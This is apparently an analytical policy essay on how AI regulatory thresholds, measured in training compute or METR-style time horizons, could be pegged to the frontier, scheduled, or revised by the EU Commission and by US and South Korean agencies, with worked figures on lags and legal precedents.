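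The factor k also corresponds to a length of time. A model with half the best time horizon is one doubling behind the leader. So if d = 4 and there is no lag, k = 0.5 would cover models up to four months behind, and k = 0.1 would cover models up to 13 months behind.

### Why a peg steadies the number of models

The best evidence on how many models a peg would cover comes from compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed fixed compute thresholds by 2028, and how many would exceed "frontier-connected thresholds", which are set relative to the largest training run. In their example, a regulator identifies the largest existing model every three months and applies extra reporting duties to any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. This is a peg with k = 0.1 and a lag of up to three months.

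The projection started from the total computing power available for AI. Past training runs suggested that this was growing 6.3-fold a year, and a published forecast suggested 3.4-fold. The central rate of about 4.1-fold is an average that gives the forecast three times as much weight. The projection assumed that developers would use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

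Next, Kumar and Manning divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models. In those years, about 90% of training compute typically went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They drew the largest model's share at random from between 5% and 50%. The program then drew models from each size range until it had used up the compute for that range. They ran the program 1,000 times, and the table gives the medians of those runs, with 90% intervals in brackets.

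| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10^25 by year's end | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total above 10^26 by year's end | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The table somewhat overstates the peg's advantage because the first two rows are running totals, while the last counts only new models. The medians imply 22 new models above 10^25 in 2025 and 48 in 2028. The yearly number therefore still more than doubles, while the pegged count hardly changes.

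A short calculation shows why. Let C be the compute that developers spend in a year on models they release, and s the share that goes to the largest one. The largest run then uses sC operations. Models within a factor of ten of it range from sC/10 to sC, with a geometric mean of about 0.32sC, and together they use about 0.9C. Their number is roughly

n = 0.9C / 0.32sC ≈ 2.8 / s

C cancels out, so if everyone's budget grows tenfold, the largest run and the models near it all become ten times bigger, and the number of models within the band stays the same.

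With a fixed threshold, the number of new models above it grows each year because the frontier moves further past it. Under the same assumptions, each lower band (from a tenth to a hundredth of the largest run, and so on) contains about as many models as the top one. Growth of 4.1-fold a year moves the frontier up by about 0.6 of a band. With 15 models in each band, the number of new models above 10^25 should therefore rise by about nine each year. The forecast's yearly medians of 22, 32, 40 and 48 fit this closely.

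The steady count depends on the largest run's share of the year's training compute. Under the formula, about 56 models fall within the band if that share is 5%, but only five or six if it is half. Kumar and Manning used the same range of shares for every year from 2025 to 2028, so the stable median largely follows from that assumption. For 2024 they set the largest run at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, about a tenth of the total, and their median was 31 models. The actual numbers from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. Kumar and Manning also expect more developers to train at the largest scales, which would lower the share and raise the count. A regulator could plan for about 15 models a year but would need the capacity to handle twice as many.

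The forecasts for fixed thresholds are more sensitive to the method. Under the paper's alternative assumptions, the 2028 median for the 10^25 threshold ranges from 137 to 359 models. The highest figure comes from giving smaller models a larger share of compute to correct for a database that omits many of them. That omission matters less for a peg, because models near the frontier are usually notable enough to be included. All historical counts from 2020 to 2023 fell within the method's 90% intervals, but this is a weak test because the method was fitted to data that include those years.

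Nobody has made such a forecast for time horizons, but the same reasoning should apply if developers stay about the same number of months behind the leader. At 4.1-fold annual growth, compute takes about 20 months to increase tenfold. Time horizons take 13 months to do so at d = 4 and 23 months at d = 7, so the number of models within a factor of ten of the frontier might be similar. If d shortens while developers stay the same number of months behind, fewer of them will have models in that range.

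### Rising with the danger, or freezing the frontier

A steady workload is useful to a regulator, but it is no evidence of whether the exempt models are safe. At d = 4, a threshold of half the frontier would rise from 8 hours in April 2026 to 64 hours a year later. A model with a 40-hour time horizon, well beyond the April 2026 frontier, would be exempt by late January 2027, although its capabilities would be unchanged and it would probably be cheaper to run. Kumar and Manning make the same reservation about their compute peg, saying that whether it is preferable depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

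The obvious fix is to cap the threshold at a set number of hours. Legislators would then have to decide what level is dangerous, which the peg had let them avoid.

Pegging the threshold causes a different problem if the law bans models above it instead of requiring reports. If k is at or below 1, nobody may beat the record, so the record and the threshold both stop moving. A ban at half of a 16-hour frontier would become a fixed ban at 8 hours, even though no legislator voted for that number.

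With k above 1, the cap limits how fast time horizons can grow. Suppose k = 2 and the lag is 12 months, so that no model may have more than twice the best time horizon of a year earlier. Starting from 16 hours, developers could reach 32 hours after one year and 64 after two. Without the cap, growth at d = 4 would take them to 1,024 hours in two years. If developers always reach the cap, though, a schedule that doubles every 12 months would set the same limits without measuring the frontier.

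The two would differ if a developer outside the law's reach set the record. A foreign model with a 100-hour time horizon would raise the domestic cap to 200 hours a year later. Legislators who worry about falling behind other countries might want that, but it would give foreign developers control over how fast domestic ones could advance. An act with such a cap therefore has to specify whether foreign models count towards F.

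### Choosing the frontier value

A threshold pegged to the frontier must also specify whether unreleased models count toward it. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. In 2026, its list of recent models without a published time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, so a frontier value based on METR's published figures would have left out even some prominent public models.

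Leaving internal models out of F lowers it and makes the law stricter. If a company has an internal model four months ahead of anything public and d = 4, a threshold set at half the public frontier is only a quarter of the true frontier. Including internal models would raise the threshold, and a company could then exempt its older products by reporting a strong model that outsiders had no chance to test. It is safer to calculate F only from models that an independent evaluator has tested, but to apply the law's duties to unreleased models as well.

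Thresholds pegged to training compute have a similar problem. The largest known training run is only about a fifth of the size the earlier trend implied, and companies publish too little to tell which figure is closer to the actual largest run. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest known run could therefore be too low by a factor of five.

Developers could also influence F through their test scores. Suppose the leading company's model scores 16 hours, its closest rival's scores 10, and k = 0.5. The leader can't easily escape the law by underperforming, because it would have to score below 5 hours, half its rival's score. But by scoring 11 hours, it could lower the threshold from 8 hours to 5.5 and bring competitors with 6-hour and 7-hour models under the law.

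The same company might prefer a higher threshold. If most of its revenue comes from a cheap 9-hour model, it could give the evaluators better tools and a larger running budget for its flagship. If the flagship then scored 20 hours, the threshold would rise to 10 and the cheap model would become exempt. A company could also raise the threshold by releasing a record-breaking model just before the reference date, or keep it from rising by waiting until just after.

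One remedy is to test every model with the same tools and budget. Another is to set F to the median score of the best models from the three leading developers. With scores of 16, 10 and 9 hours, F would be 10, and it would stay at 10 even if the leader scored 40. A single developer would have little influence on F, but F would usually be below the real frontier. Legislators could compensate with a larger k.

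Measurement error is harder to remove. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. A threshold set at half the frontier would be 8 hours based on the central estimate, but half the true frontier could have been anywhere from about 4 to 27 hours. An agency would have to publish one number, and its choice would determine whether some developers had legal duties.

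A threshold pegged to the frontier, such as half the best model's time horizon, also requires evaluators to measure that horizon, which they can't do reliably once the best models have outgrown the task suite. They can still apply a fixed threshold of 8 hours, because they only have to find out whether a model is above or below it.

Both the frontier score and the score of the model under review contain measurement error. If each is accurate to within a factor of two and the errors are independent, the ratio between them is accurate only to within a factor of about 2.7. The highest of several uncertain scores also tends to be too high. Among five equally capable models, each measured to within a factor of two, the top score would typically be about 1.5 times the true value.

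Errors that affect every model equally, such as human completion times that are consistently too long, cancel out of the ratio, which is an advantage over a threshold set at a fixed number of hours.

Legislators could reduce the random errors by defining F as the current value of a trend line through all record-setting models from the past two years. A single lucky score would then move the threshold only slightly. But the trend line would respond slowly to a real acceleration, which would add to the lag.

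### What existing indexed rules follow

The closest precedent is the AI Diffusion rule, a US export rule that never took practical effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of sensitive technology, issued it in January 2025. The rule required a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 operations or more. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance.

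The 10^26 figure was only a minimum. According to Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025), a closed model was exempt even above 10^26 if it was less powerful than the most advanced model with openly available weights. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) adds that the comparison depended on the number of training operations. In effect, the threshold was

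T = max(10^26, O)

where O is the training compute of the largest open-weight model. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the largest open models at the time, was well below 10^26, so the fixed minimum applied. BIS did not believe that any existing model met the conditions for control.

The peg had a better justification than keeping the number of models steady, because once anyone can download a model, requiring a licence for weaker closed models does little to keep that level of capability from foreign users. If compute tracks capability, the threshold would have risen only after the corresponding capability was public.

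That condition often fails. If xAI published the weights of Grok 4, every closed model trained with less compute would become exempt, including any that were better because their developers had trained them more efficiently. A very capable open model such as DeepSeek-V3 would not have moved the threshold, because its training used so little compute.

Compute is still much easier to look up than a time horizon, because an outsider can often estimate O from an open model's published details without running a test. Even so, someone had to decide which open model was the largest. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* reports that exporters could ask BIS for a ruling or classify their own models using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced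 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS's official record (2025) lists a follow-up rule to rescind it.

Merger control uses a much steadier index. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the US antitrust authorities before large mergers. In 2000 Congress set the basic threshold at $50 million and provided for annual adjustments in line with gross national product, starting in 2005. By 2025 the threshold had reached $126.4 million, growth of about 4.5% a year.

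No merging company can noticeably change the national product, and government statisticians already calculate it for other purposes. Because it grows slowly, delay also does little harm. If the figures are five months old when the new threshold takes effect, the threshold is about 2% too low. With the same lag, a time-horizon threshold would be too low by a factor of 2.4 at d = 4.

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, pegs its standards to the best product on the market, much as a time-horizon peg would follow the most capable AI model. For each type of appliance or vehicle, officials identify the most efficient model on sale, allow for expected technical progress, and make the result the standard for a target year several years ahead. Each manufacturer has to meet the standard on average across the products it sells. A company could hold back an unusually efficient air conditioner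 to keep the future standard low, but it would lose a selling point.

Officials can measure an air conditioner's efficiency in a laboratory from its electricity use and the heat it moves. Another laboratory should get nearly the same result, and the test doesn't become too easy as products improve. A time-horizon test, by contrast, needs longer tasks and new human timings as models improve. Under Top Runner, the company with the most efficient product has the least left to do, whereas a time-horizon peg puts duties on the leader first. AI companies would therefore have less reason than appliance makers to want an accurate measurement.

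### A growth schedule

A scheduled threshold needs no frontier value. Legislators choose a starting number H0 and an assumed doubling time p, and the threshold follows

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/p)

With a growth schedule, a developer can calculate today what the threshold will be on the day it plans to release a model. Competitors' releases and disputed tests of the frontier can't change it. Evaluators still have to test the developer's own model, but that model's score is the only uncertain one used in the decision.

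The weakness of a growth schedule is that its assumed doubling time, p, may be wrong. If the true doubling time is d, the ratio of the frontier to the threshold changes by a factor of 2^(t/d − t/p) over time t. The table shows how far a schedule with p = 7 falls behind.

| Time since the start | True d = 2.9 months | True d = 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.4-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 2 years | 29-fold | 5.9-fold |
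| 3 years | 155-fold | 14.5-fold |

A growth schedule set in early 2025 could easily have fallen behind the frontier. The frontier was then about one hour, and METR's new estimate of the doubling time was seven months. A threshold based on those two numbers would have reached four hours 14 months later, in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours that month, four or more times the threshold.

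A threshold that rises too fast affects fewer models than one that rises too slowly, but the effect is worse. Suppose the threshold starts at half the frontier and legislators assume the frontier doubles every four months, when it actually doubles every seven. The threshold overtakes the frontier after a little more than nine months, and the law then covers no models. If legislators instead assume seven months and the true figure is four, the threshold falls to about a twelfth of the frontier after two years. The regulator then has too many models to supervise but still covers the leading ones. Legislators who are unsure of the doubling time should therefore prefer a schedule that rises too slowly, provided that the duties are light enough for the extra developers to bear.

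The AI Diffusion rule also set a schedule for chips. Approved data-centre operators from outside a group of close US allies could install computing power in a country up to a limit that rose by calendar quarter. According to ArentFox Schiff, the limit for each company and country began at 633 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined computing power, in the first quarter of 2025. It reached 5,064 million in 2027, an eightfold increase in two years, or a doubling every eight months on average.

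Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that BIS set the limits one generation behind what it thought companies needed to train the most advanced models. The schedule was therefore meant to keep the limits a fixed lag behind the frontier, based on forecast rather than measured growth. But if the computing power needed at the frontier grew fourfold a year, it would grow 16-fold over the same two years, and the ratio of that computing power to the limits would double.

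The limits also rose by equal amounts for several quarters at a time, while the frontier was growing by a roughly constant percentage. The first quarterly step added 50% and the last added 19%. Such a schedule falls behind exponential growth even if its average rate is right at first. Raising the limits by a fixed percentage each quarter would avoid that.

BIS set a three-year schedule to give industry predictability, but declined to set allocations for later years because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing (*Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). An expiry date limits the error a wrong forecast can cause. If a formula assumed that time horizons double every seven months but they actually doubled every four, the threshold would be too low by a factor of 2.4 at the end of a one-year schedule, and the next schedule could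 start from the measured frontier.

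## Revision by delegated act in the European Union

A legislature that doesn't trust a formula can let an executive body change the number instead. The EU's AI Act does this for its threshold of 10^25 operations, which the Commission may revise by delegated act. A delegated act amends or supplements non-essential parts of an EU law and takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of national ministers objects. The Commission might be able to use the same power to bring a time horizon into European law without a new statute.

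### What the Commission may change

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", assessed with suitable technical tools, including indicators and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The figure of 10^25 only creates a presumption, so a model trained with less compute can also have such capabilities, and its provider would then have to notify the Commission. But without an official benchmark that defines the level, a provider below 10^25 can hardly know that its model has reached it.

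Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds, and to supplement benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Recital 111 describes the compute figure as an "initial threshold" to which the Commission should add measures of capability. These should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk. A time horizon clearly measures capability, but it is harder to defend as a measure of generality because METR's tasks come mostly from software work.

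According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a provider that contests its model's classification under Article 52 can support its case with benchmark results, but the duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. A provider could therefore already submit a short time horizon as evidence against the classification.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must then consider the seven criteria in Springflod's *Annex XIII* (2024), a copy of the original text. Some concern size, such as the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Others concern reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The criterion closest to a time horizon covers capability benchmarks and evaluations,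 including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Under Article 52, the Commission may also update this list by delegated act.

Article 97 of the AI Act sets the conditions for all these powers. The delegation runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes this. Either institution can revoke it at any time, though acts already in force remain valid. The Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state before adopting an act.

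### The limit in Article 290

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the legislature delegate only the power to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a law. In a 2012 ruling on patrols at sea borders, the EU's Court of Justice explained that an element is essential if it requires political choices between conflicting interests. Parliament and the Council have to make those choices themselves.

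The EU legislature made most of the essential choices in the AI Act itself. It decided that the most advanced models need extra oversight, what their providers must do and how large the fines can be, and it explicitly asked for capability benchmarks. A delegated act that used a time horizon to help identify the most advanced models would probably stay within the limit on delegated powers. A delegated act that required a licence for models with time horizons above 40 hours, or banned them, would exceed that limit because it would add a consequence that the legislature never chose.

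A risk-based threshold would also be legally vulnerable, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Suppose the Commission set the threshold at eight hours because it considered models with that time horizon dangerous. Once the most advanced models reached 100 hours, an eight-hour model would be just as dangerous but would no longer match them. The 10^25 threshold has also fallen behind the frontier, but the legislature set it, and the Commission has less freedom in setting thresholds. Unless the Act were amended, a time-horizon threshold would therefore have to be frontier-based and keep rising.

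In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a delegated act on transport funding because the Commission had amended the text of the law when it only had the power to supplement it. Article 51 lets the Commission amend thresholds but only supplement benchmarks, so the safest form for a time-horizon rule is probably a separate act that explains how to assess high-impact capabilities without changing the wording of Article 51.

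A provider could also challenge the test in court. In 2013 the manufacturer Dyson challenged the EU's energy label for vacuum cleaners, which the Commission had introduced by delegated act. The General Court annulled the label in 2018 because the official test used empty dust containers, while the underlying law required information about energy consumption during use. The court treated this requirement as an essential element of the law. An AI company could similarly argue that short, automatically scored software tasks are too weak a measure of general capability. Over five years a time horizon doubles more than eight times even at d = 7, so a ruling that slow would come long after the disputed number was out of date.

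### How long a revision takes

To revise a threshold, the Commission first gathers evidence, for which it may order studies or hold a public call. Officials then write a draft and discuss it with the member states' experts. The Commission normally publishes the draft for four weeks of public feedback, revises it and adopts it. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. They can reject the act but can't change it. If both announce early that they won't object, the act can enter into force sooner.

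During the objection period alone, the frontier grows 1.7-fold to 2.8-fold at d = 4 and 1.3-fold to 1.8-fold at d = 7.

The Commission had not changed the 10^25 threshold by July 2026, so evidence on how long the full process takes has to come from other laws. Three of the delegated acts in the table were adopted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which has the same objection period as the AI Act. The other defines which investments count as climate-friendly under the EU's "taxonomy" of sustainable activities. Its objection period was four months, extendable by two.

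| Delegated act | Months from draft to adoption | Months from adoption to publication | Total | Frontier growth at d = 4 | Frontier growth at d = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory fees for platforms (2022–23) | 2.3 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 2.6-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Independent audits of platforms (2023–24) | 5.5 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 4.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Researchers' access to platform data (2024–25) | 8.1 | 3.2 | 11.3 | 7.1-fold | 3.1-fold |
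| Climate criteria for investments (2020–21) | 6.5 | 6.2 | 12.7 | 9.0-fold | 3.5-fold |

The count of months starts on the day the Commission published its draft, so it excludes the time spent gathering evidence and most of the drafting. For the act on data access, the Commission published the draft a year and a half after it opened the call for evidence.

A time-horizon threshold would be technically difficult and the companies would contest it, so a revision would probably take as long as the three slower acts, which took 9 to 13 months from draft to publication. Gathering evidence and holding expert meetings would add six months, on an optimistic estimate, for a total of 15 to 19 months. In that time, the frontier time horizon would grow 13-fold to 27-fold if it doubles every four months (d = 4), and 4-fold to 7-fold if it doubles every seven (d = 7).

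The Commission would therefore still depend on a forecast. Suppose officials begin work when the frontier is at 16 hours and want the threshold to be half the frontier when it takes effect 15 months later. They would need to choose about 108 hours if the frontier doubles every 4 months (d = 4), but about 35 hours if it doubles every 7 months (d = 7).

Revision by delegated act is no faster than the Digital Omnibus, which took eight months, but the AI Act took 40 months, from April 2021 to August 2024. A delegated act also lets the Commission change one number without reopening the rest of the law.

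### Designation or a new presumption

The European Commission could use a time horizon as one piece of evidence when deciding whether to designate a particular model. This needs no delegated act, because Annex XIII already includes evaluations of capability and autonomy. In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission writes that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in designating the model behind an agent.

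Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, and an evaluator finds that its time horizon is close to the frontier. The Commission could ask for access to the model, repeat the test, hear the developer and decide whether to designate the model. The test might take a couple of weeks, and the whole procedure could take a few months. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission designated the first 19 very large platforms and search engines in April 2023, a little over two months after the deadline for publishing their user numbers. An AI designation would probably take longer, because officials would have to weigh seven criteria instead of checking one number.

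The other possibility is a delegated act that presumes any model with at least a given time horizon has high-impact capabilities, in addition to the existing presumption for models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. By the estimate above, this would take more than a year, but it would then apply to every provider at once. The provider would have to notify the Commission and prove that its model was an exception, whereas the Commission has to make the case for a designation. If efficient models like DeepSeek's R1 were tested, the new presumption would cover many of those that the compute threshold misses.

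It is uncertain whether the Commission has the power to do this. Article 51 ties the existing presumption to compute, and the power to supplement benchmarks might not include attaching a presumption to them. The Commission takes the broader view in its published answers on general-purpose models, where it says it could adjust the existing threshold, add others, or do both. That is a reasonable reading of Article 51, but the courts would make the final decision.

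Annulment of the delegated act would have wider effects than annulment of a single designation, because it would remove the presumption for everyone. Annulling a designation would affect only one model, and a court might uphold the designation if the time horizon was only one of several reasons for it. A company could challenge the act directly in some circumstances, or wait until the Commission enforced it and then argue that the act was unlawful.

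If the Commission designated one model after another because each had passed the same number of hours, a provider could argue that it had created a general threshold without following the procedure for one. In a similar dispute in September 2025, the General Court annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok under the Digital Services Act, because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions instead of a delegated act.

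Designation also gives developers less warning than a published numerical threshold, because they can't easily predict how officials will weigh seven criteria. A designated developer has to wait six months before it can ask for a reassessment, and it needs new reasons that have arisen since the designation. By then the frontier will have grown 2.8-fold at d = 4. That growth may be a good reason, because the model may no longer be equivalent to the most advanced ones.

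Designation is therefore better for a new, capable model, but a presumption makes more sense if such models become common. The Commission could start by designating individual models and use that experience to set a numerical threshold for the presumption.

### Why the power may go unused

The law firm Pinsent Masons reads Article 51 as a statutory duty to update the thresholds when necessary. But the article sets no date, and the Commission decides when a change is necessary. Parliament and the Council wrote a stricter duty into the Digital Omnibus, which, in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts on overlapping product rules by 2 August 2027.

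The Commission may fail to act even when the law sets a deadline. An EU law on biocides required it to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. Sweden sued, and the General Court ruled in 2015 that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late. A government that sued over a failure to update the AI Act's threshold would have a weaker case, because it would first have to show that an update was necessary.

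Some delay is reasonable, because the evidence is hard to assess. One of the six studies in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (European Commission, 2025) proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities from many existing benchmarks. It uses principal components analysis, which condenses many related scores into one or a few numbers. If models that do well in mathematics also tend to do well in coding and science, a single scale captures most of the differences between them, and the models near the top have high-impact capabilities.

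Such a scale covers more subjects than a time horizon, so it better fits the requirement of generality. But its unit has no everyday meaning, and the scale has to change whenever models become too capable for its benchmarks to measure. The Commission would have to choose between measures that can rank the same models differently, then defend its choice to the companies whose models exceed the threshold.

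Legal certainty is another reason to wait. Pinsent Masons notes that the Act's recitals expect providers to know in advance whether a model will pass the compute threshold, because providers allocate computing power before training. Lowering the threshold could bring in training runs already under way, while raising it would mean that some companies had spent money on compliance they no longer needed. Frequent revisions would keep the threshold current but remove much of the certainty companies want. Bertuzzi describes the threshold as an early test of how the Act will reconcile adaptability with legal predictability.

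Governments and companies can also slow a revision. France and Germany, which wanted a threshold above 10^25, couldn't veto a delegated act on their own, because an objection requires a qualified majority in the Council or a majority of all members of Parliament. But each government sends an expert to the consultation on the draft, and the Commission has little reason to publish an act that several large countries dislike. The Commission also faces pressure from outside the EU. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google heavily under another digital law.

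It is also unclear who would do the work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit in charge of the new powers over advanced models had 36 people in July. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, those powers include requesting information, evaluating models, requiring safety measures, imposing fines and withdrawing a model from the market. The Digital Omnibus now promises the AI Office "adequate resources", but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

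Responding to incidents takes up the time of the same people who would revise the threshold. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety failures, and that campaigners want the EU to build the capacity to verify the compute and test results that providers declare. The Commission gave national representatives an overview of technological developments at the AI Board meeting on 18 November 2026, but Uuk's account of the meeting does not mention a revision of the threshold.

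The Commission can also leave an outdated threshold in place, because prioritizing among the models above it or designating a dangerous model below it is easier than adopting a revision that could be challenged in court.

### The Digital Services Act's population trigger

The Digital Services Act leaves the Commission much less choice. It places heavier duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which was about 10% of the population in 2020. If the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level, the Commission must adopt a delegated act that sets the threshold at 10% of the new population, rounded to a whole million. After an adjustment, the 5% change is measured from the population in the year of that adjustment.

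The EU had about 447 million inhabitants in 2020, so an update would be triggered if the population rose to roughly 470 million or fell to roughly 425 million. At 470 million, the threshold would rise to 47 million users. Nobody has to decide whether an update is necessary or how large it should be, which leaves little to lobby over or litigate. The population figures come from official statistics, which no platform can influence.

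The rule has not yet been triggered, however, because the population grew by less than 1% between 2020 and 2025. The AI frontier grows by 5% in about nine days at d = 4 and fifteen days at d = 7, so a time-horizon trigger would have to be much larger. A fourfold increase, for example, takes 8 months at d = 4 and 14 at d = 7. If the delegated act then took nine months or more, the frontier would have quadrupled again at d = 4 before the first adjustment took effect. To keep up, the Commission would need a shorter procedure as well as a trigger that makes it act.

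Even with a clear trigger, companies can also dispute whether they are above the threshold. The fashion retailer Zalando contested its designation by arguing that only customers who saw products from outside sellers should count as users of its platform. That would have put it below the threshold of 45 million users, but the Commission had counted more than 83 million. The General Court sided with the Commission in September 2025, more than two years after the designation.

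## Revision by agencies in the United States and elsewhere

The European Commission may revise the EU's compute threshold, but it can also leave it unchanged for years. In the United States, laws and bills on frontier AI range from giving an agency full control of the threshold to letting it only recommend changes.

### Who may change the number

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the revising official the most power. It required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and then update them "as needed on a regular basis", in consultation with the defence, energy, foreign and intelligence departments. The threshold of 10^26 operations applied only until the Secretary defined those conditions. "Technical conditions" is a broad phrase, so the Secretary could probably have replaced compute with a capability measure such as a time horizon.

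The Commerce Department never completed a revision. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule that kept the 10^26 threshold for models and gave the public a month to comment. There was little urgency, since no released model was known to have passed 10^26. The bureau had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order four months after the proposal. A new president can revoke any threshold set by executive order in the same way.

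California's SB 1047 would have given an agency less freedom. Both chambers passed it in late August 2024 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024), and the governor vetoed it a month later. The bill set the compute threshold at 10^26 operations until 1 January 2027, after which the state's Government Operations Agency would have set it by regulation. If the agency missed that date, the old figure would have stayed in force until it acted. According to the Legislature's digest of the bill, a board would also have had to approve the regulations before they took effect.

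The agency could not have changed the bill's other condition, a training cost above $100 million, which rose only with inflation. DeepSeek put the cost of its final training run for V3 at about $5.6 million, less than a tenth of that minimum. The bill would therefore not have covered an efficient model like V3 even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 3 × 10^24 to include it.

SB 53, which California enacted instead, leaves the decision with the legislature. The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" through rulemaking, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Under the final text (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*), the Department of Technology assesses the evidence every year and makes nonbinding recommendations on whether and how to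 change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

The statute also lists factors the department must consider, and most of them favour compute over time horizons. The test should be simple and, if possible, let developers determine before training whether the law will cover them. A time horizon is hard to predict before training and is not simple to measure. The department must also aim for definitions that people outside the company can verify. Time horizons have an advantage here, because an evaluator with access to a released model can test them, while outsiders can only guess how much compute was used to train most closed models. Still, a department that followed this list would find it hard to recommend a threshold in hours as the main definition.

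South Korea's executive can change the number in the country's AI threshold but not the unit. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, places risk-management duties on AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. That level is 10^26 operations. The government published the draft decree on 12 November 2025, took comments for 40 days and had the decree in force ten weeks after publication. The National Assembly doesn't vote on decrees. In ten weeks the frontier time horizon grows by about half at d = 4 and by about a quarter at d = 7, much less than it grows during the European procedure. But because the Act itself refers to compute, ministers who wanted a threshold in hours would probably need a new law from the Assembly.

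| Law or bill | Who revises | What the reviser may do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Secretary of Commerce | Replace the technical conditions | As needed, regularly |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | State agency, with a board's approval | Reset the compute figure but not the cost condition | From 2027 |
| SB 53 | State department | Recommend new definitions to the legislature | Every year from 2027 |
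| South Korea's AI Basic Act | President, by decree | Set the compute figure | Any time |

### California's first recommendations

The California Department of Technology's first report is due on 1 January 2027. The department considered only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The report's entry in the State of California's public register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed nothing filed as of August, and a later news search found no sign of a filing.

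Even if the department reported on time, the definition would not change until the legislature passed a bill and it took effect. A California bill that becomes law in the autumn normally takes effect the following January, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to make it urgent. A new definition would then apply from January 2028, 19 months after the department stopped taking comments. In those 19 months, the frontier time horizon would grow 27-fold if d = 4 and more than 6-fold if d = 7.

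The delay does less damage under SB 53 than it would under a licensing law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, with companies designing their own risk management and public bodies checking their claims. A definition that is too broad makes harmless developers disclose more than they need to, but if it is too narrow, the state learns nothing about some of the models it wanted to know about.

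A panel of experts convened by Governor Newsom under an executive order issued recommendations for California on 18 November 2026, separate from the report that SB 53 requires. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the panel's main proposals: state safety standards, independent testing throughout development, power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The list does not include a change to the 10^26 definition.

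A power to cap would let an agency set a number, or at least make a judgement, which is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the proposals would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, which is one possible basis for a cap. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

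### Updating rules in federal proposals

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law that an agency could update. Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans and that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January.

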